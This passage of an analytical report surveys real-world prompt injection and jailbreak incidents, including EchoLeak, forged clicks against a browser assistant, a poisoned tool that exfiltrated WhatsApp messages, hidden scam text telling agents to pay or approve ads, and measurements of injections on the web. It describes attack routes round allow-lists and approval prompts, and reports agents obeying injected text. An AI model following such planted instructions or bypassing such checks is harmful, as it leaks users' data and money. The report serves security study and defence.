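The browser rule was enforced in code and worked as written, stopping the image from loading directly from the attacker's server. But its list of allowed sources mistakenly included a service that would fetch any address. This kind of mistake is easier to fix permanently than a classifier's, because a developer can remove the entry from the list, whereas an attacker can always try another wording against a classifier.

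Microsoft rated the flaw critical, with a score of 9.3 out of 10. It also said nobody had exploited it, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. A lack of customer complaints would be weak evidence of that, since the attack gave customers so little to notice. But Microsoft was probably in a good position to look for the stolen details, because they would have passed through its own Teams service.

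Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known use of prompt injection to take data from a deployed AI product. The only known use, however, was by the Aim Labs researchers who discovered it. Willison's *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* describes it as an extended version of an attack already seen in a dozen products. All of them had what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send information out. Removing any one of these prevents the theft, whether or not the model recognises the injection. The Aim Labs researchers, quoted in TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*, made a similar point about privileges, objecting that an "underprivileged email" should not be able to relate to privileged data.

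### Demonstrations on browser and coding agents

In July 2026 four teams published attacks on AI agents within about ten days. Only one was prompt injection, although Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, presents all four as examples of the same flaw. In the prompt injection attack, an email planted false memories in an assistant. This can do more lasting damage than an ordinary injection, because an assistant that keeps notes between conversations may rely on a false one long after the user has deleted the email. The other three were an attack that poisoned a model's weights, a survey of the connectors that link assistants to other services, and a forged mouse click.

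Manifold Security found that Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, did not check whether a person had made the click that starts any of its nine built-in tasks. Another browser extension could fake the click with six lines of code and make Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. Training the model to resist injections would not have helped, because Claude read no hostile instructions. It carried out a built-in task that the software wrongly treated as the user's request.

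Two limits in code reduced the damage. The Hacker News (2026) reports that other extensions could once send Claude any prompt, but in May Anthropic restricted them to a fixed set of tasks. By default, users also had to approve the task in an on-screen box, unless they had switched on "Act without asking". The approval box works only if users notice that they never asked for the task. The underlying flaw was still unpatched on July 14.

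In August 2026, Zenity Labs demonstrated prompt injection on five AI browsers at the Black Hat security conference: Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, Perplexity Comet, ChatGPT Atlas and Copilot in Edge. According to Notebookcheck, the attacker needed only an email, a calendar invitation or a link under a social media post, and the victim did not have to click anything. In March, Zenity had shown the flaw only on Comet. Success on five companies' products suggests that the flaw is not due to one developer's carelessness. The demonstration does not show how reliable the attacks were, because a conference audience sees the attempts that worked.

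Coding agents can do more harm than browsers because they run commands. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026), an unsigned essay, describes several demonstrations. In December 2025 Rein Daelman of Aikido Security filed a report with the public project for Gemini CLI, Google's coding assistant. The report contained hidden instructions. Software put the text of such reports directly into an agent's prompt, and the agent ran commands that revealed the project's access keys. The attack needed no other weakness, because anyone could file a report and the agent that read the reports had access to the keys. Google fixed the problem within four days.

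Some of these demonstrations got past rules enforced in code. In October 2025 Will Vandevanter of Trail of Bits tested coding agents that could run certain commands, such as file searches, without asking the user. The software checked the name of each command but not its options, and some options make a search tool start another program. A mail assistant would have the same flaw if a rule let it write to the gardening club but didn't check whom else it copied in.

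User approval can have similar gaps. In April 2025 Invariant Labs built a tool presented as supplying a random fact of the day. After installation, the tool changed its description to include instructions about a separate WhatsApp tool, and the agent then sent the user's message history to a stranger's number. The user had already approved the WhatsApp tool, but that approval did not cover the first tool's instructions for using it.

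### Scam pages written for agents

Criminals have started to put text aimed at AI systems in web pages. *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Palo Alto Networks' research group Unit 42, describes an advertisement for "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. Its creators added text, invisible to human visitors, to tell any AI system reviewing the advertisement that a compliance team had already approved it. An automated reviewer that accepted this claim would have let the scam reach the public. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such text fooled an ad checker in actual use.

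Other pages on Unit 42's list contained instructions for agents to donate money, buy running shoes or send $5,000 through PayPal. Unit 42 rates severity by the action requested, not by how likely an agent is to comply, so a bare demand for $5,000 gets the same "high" rating as the more careful advertising scam.

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, from July 2026, reports two more live scams. One site posed as the documentation for a Python library and used keywords to rank highly in searches for that library. An agent that opened the site while fixing a programming error would read that the error came from a missing licence key, which cost $3. Instructions for the agent were in a hidden part of the page and in the structured data that websites provide for search engines. The site also offered the worthless key to human visitors.

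To see whether agents would pay, Zscaler built one with browsing and payment tools and ran it on 26 models, with no real money and no spending limit. The agent made the payment when running on four of them: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zscaler calls its results "measurable real-world impact", but only the scam page was real. There is no confirmed victim. According to SC Media, the scammer's cryptocurrency wallet had received some payments, but none matched the small sum requested on the site.

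Amit Banker of Zscaler suspects that the scammers kept the price low to stay within agents' spending limits. If so, a spending limit would be a poor safeguard here. A list of approved payees would have stopped the payment regardless of the amount.

The other scam Zscaler described was a copy of the website of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. The copy contained hidden text, meant for AI systems, that identified it as the authoritative site. When Zscaler asked the 26 models which addresses to trust and included the official site in the material, none chose the copy. Without the official site, GPT-5.4 accepted the copy when it appeared among other web sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it appeared alone. As with the forged invoice for seedlings, the remedy was to give the models a second source for comparison.

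Such findings can become exaggerated as others repeat them. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident database, says the two scams caused financial losses, although Zscaler reported none. Unit 42 and Zscaler also both list the site with the running shoes, so adding up the cases in their reports would count it twice.

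### How much injected text there is

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) give the best count of injections on the public web in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched for 3,963 phrases typical of injections across some 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts, about half of a public web archive from October 2025. They checked the matches, partly by hand, to exclude tutorials and news articles. This left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about eight pages in every million and one host in 87,000.

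The true figure is higher because a search for known phrases, like a filter that blocks them, misses injections that use other words, other languages or images. The search also misses sites that show an injection only to AI visitors, and pages that require a login.

Khodayari and colleagues added 3,312 injections from two services that scan internet-connected computers and classified the whole set by apparent purpose. Some injections had more than one purpose, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

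| Apparent purpose | Injections | Share of 15,387 |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system, mainly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 58% |
| Protecting personal information or copyright | 4,093 | 27% |
| Finding out whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 20% |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 17% |
| Promoting a product, website or person | 1,521 | 10% |
| Stealing data | 13 | 0.1% |

Most of these people are not criminals. In the web archive, site operators had written 81% of the injections on their own sites, often to keep AI companies from collecting the text. A typical one is an instruction to the visiting program to return random numbers. Users' comments, which a stranger might use to attack a site's readers, accounted for less than 2% of the injections.

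To see whether the injections worked, Khodayari and colleagues took 100 of them and asked 13 models to summarise the pages, giving each page in four formats. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 trials, or 1.6%. The rate was 4.2% for small models and 0.6% for the two closed ones. Among the formats, the rate was highest, at 3.9% across all models, when software had reduced the page to plain text. In plain text, a hidden instruction looks like any other sentence, whereas the page's code can show the model that a human visitor would not see the instruction. The rates for full code were low partly because some models failed to produce a usable answer when the input was that long.

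In six trials, a model pointed out the injection and obeyed it anyway, as in some of RETA's failures.

Google scanned several monthly versions of the same archive, each with two to three billion pages, and published its findings in April 2026. It searched for known phrases, used a Gemini model to classify the intent of each match, and had people check the results. Most of the injections were pranks, attempts to promote a business, guidance for AI summaries, or requests for AI visitors to stay away. A few were crude attempts to steal data or delete files. Google found no significant use of the advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025.

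Google also reported a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026. It gave no absolute numbers, so the rise could have been from 25 to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000. Eight pages in a million is still a very small share, even if the number is growing, but Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes the web as "slowly but surely filling up" with traps for agents.

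Unit 42 reported percentages of its own detections without giving a total. It classed 28.6% as attempts to produce irrelevant output, 14.2% as attempts to destroy data and 9.5% as attempts to get past AI moderation. Khodayari and colleagues found data destruction to be far rarer. Only 157 of the injections they counted, about 1%, tried to make the AI system run a harmful command. A security company's detections come from the places where it looks for threats, which may explain the difference.

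Unit 42's article also shows how hard it is to define what counts as prompt injection. It opens with a directive telling AI agents not to follow the commands it quotes. That directive is web page text meant to control a model on behalf of someone other than its user, but its purpose is to protect that user.

### Detections in company traffic

In the *AI Security Report 2026* (Check Point Research, 2026), the security company Check Point reports that its detections of long malicious texts rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of the prompts it observed. Check Point interprets this as growth in indirect prompt injection, because attacks hidden in documents tend to be longer than those a user types. The report does not give the number of prompts observed.

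This rate is more than 1,000 times the share of web pages with injections, but the two figures measure different things, since an attacker can email a chosen company, while most web pages may never reach an agent. Check Point's figure also depends on its detector's false alarms. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts would report a rate of about 1% even if there were no attacks.

A steady rate of false alarms would not explain a fivefold rise. But agents might have started sending longer prompts during those months, giving the detector more text to flag, or Check Point might have changed the detector. Checking a sample of the flagged prompts by hand, as Khodayari and colleagues did with their matches, would show how much of the increase was real.

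### Jailbreaks in criminal use

Jailbreaks take place in private conversations between an attacker and a model, so outsiders learn about them mainly from criminals' discussions, the tools criminals sell, and the companies that run the models. Outsiders can find injections more directly, because they leave text on a page or in a mailbox.

Check Point reports that most criminals who use AI prefer jailbroken versions of mainstream commercial models to models they run themselves. Retraining an open-weight model not to refuse would spare them the trouble of finding jailbreaks and the risk of losing an account. Their preference suggests that jailbreaks of commercial models work well enough to justify that trouble and risk. They may also prefer commercial models because these are better or because running their own is expensive.

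Check Point describes phishing kits, ready-made packages for sending fraudulent messages, that include a language model with a jailbreak built in, so buyers don't need to know how to write one. The seller has to find a method only once for every buyer to use it. In Anthropic's contests, people took an average of 27 hours to find each universal jailbreak of one system of filters. That is a serious obstacle for one person with one question, but much less of one for a seller with many customers. The comparison is loose, because those filters protect information about weapons of mass destruction, whereas a phishing message looks so much like an ordinary message from a bank that a model may write one without a jailbreak.

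Check Point says the lasting way to jailbreak an agent is now through a configuration file. A coding agent typically loads a file of standing instructions when it starts work, so an attacker who puts the jailbreak there does not have to repeat it in every conversation. This exploits the instruction hierarchy, since an agent may give its standing instructions more authority than a request typed mid-task.

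Check Point also describes AI models carrying out parts of live break-ins, including a criminal breach of several Mexican government agencies. Such cases do not by themselves prove a jailbreak. Many steps in a break-in are also used in authorised security tests, and a model may help with them because it has been given false information about who is asking.

### How field attacks compare with laboratory attacks

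The most common injection on the web is an order to ignore earlier instructions, which is also the simplest one in the laboratory. Khodayari and colleagues found such an order in 99% of their cases, but they searched for phrases of this kind, so the figure mostly reflects their method. The more careful attacks use approaches that also worked in tests. The $3 licence key looks like a necessary step in the user's task, as do many of the attacks that succeeded for Nasr and colleagues. The false approval in the advertisement is a claim of authority, like the false administrator details in GPT-Red's message to the vending machine.

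The web injections resemble a static test. 54 templates account for 95% of them, and of the affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, two-thirds already contained an injection then. The attackers apparently wrote the injections once and left them, with no way of knowing whether any model had followed them. The 1.6% success rate is therefore for old, unrevised text and does not show what a determined attacker could achieve. EchoLeak was closer to an adaptive attack. Its discoverers started with a link that the victim had to click, then tried an image that loaded automatically but was blocked by the browser, and finally used an approved address to get the image past the block.

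None of the prompt injections described here required access to a model's weights, gradients or activations. One of the July attacks did involve weights, but it changed the model itself instead of hijacking it with text. Someone may still have practised on an open model first, since readers can't tell from a finished email how its wording was developed. Searches for known phrases would also miss the gibberish that gradient attacks usually produce. Aim Labs did need detailed knowledge of the software around Copilot, namely which link formats its filter removed and which addresses its browser rule allowed.
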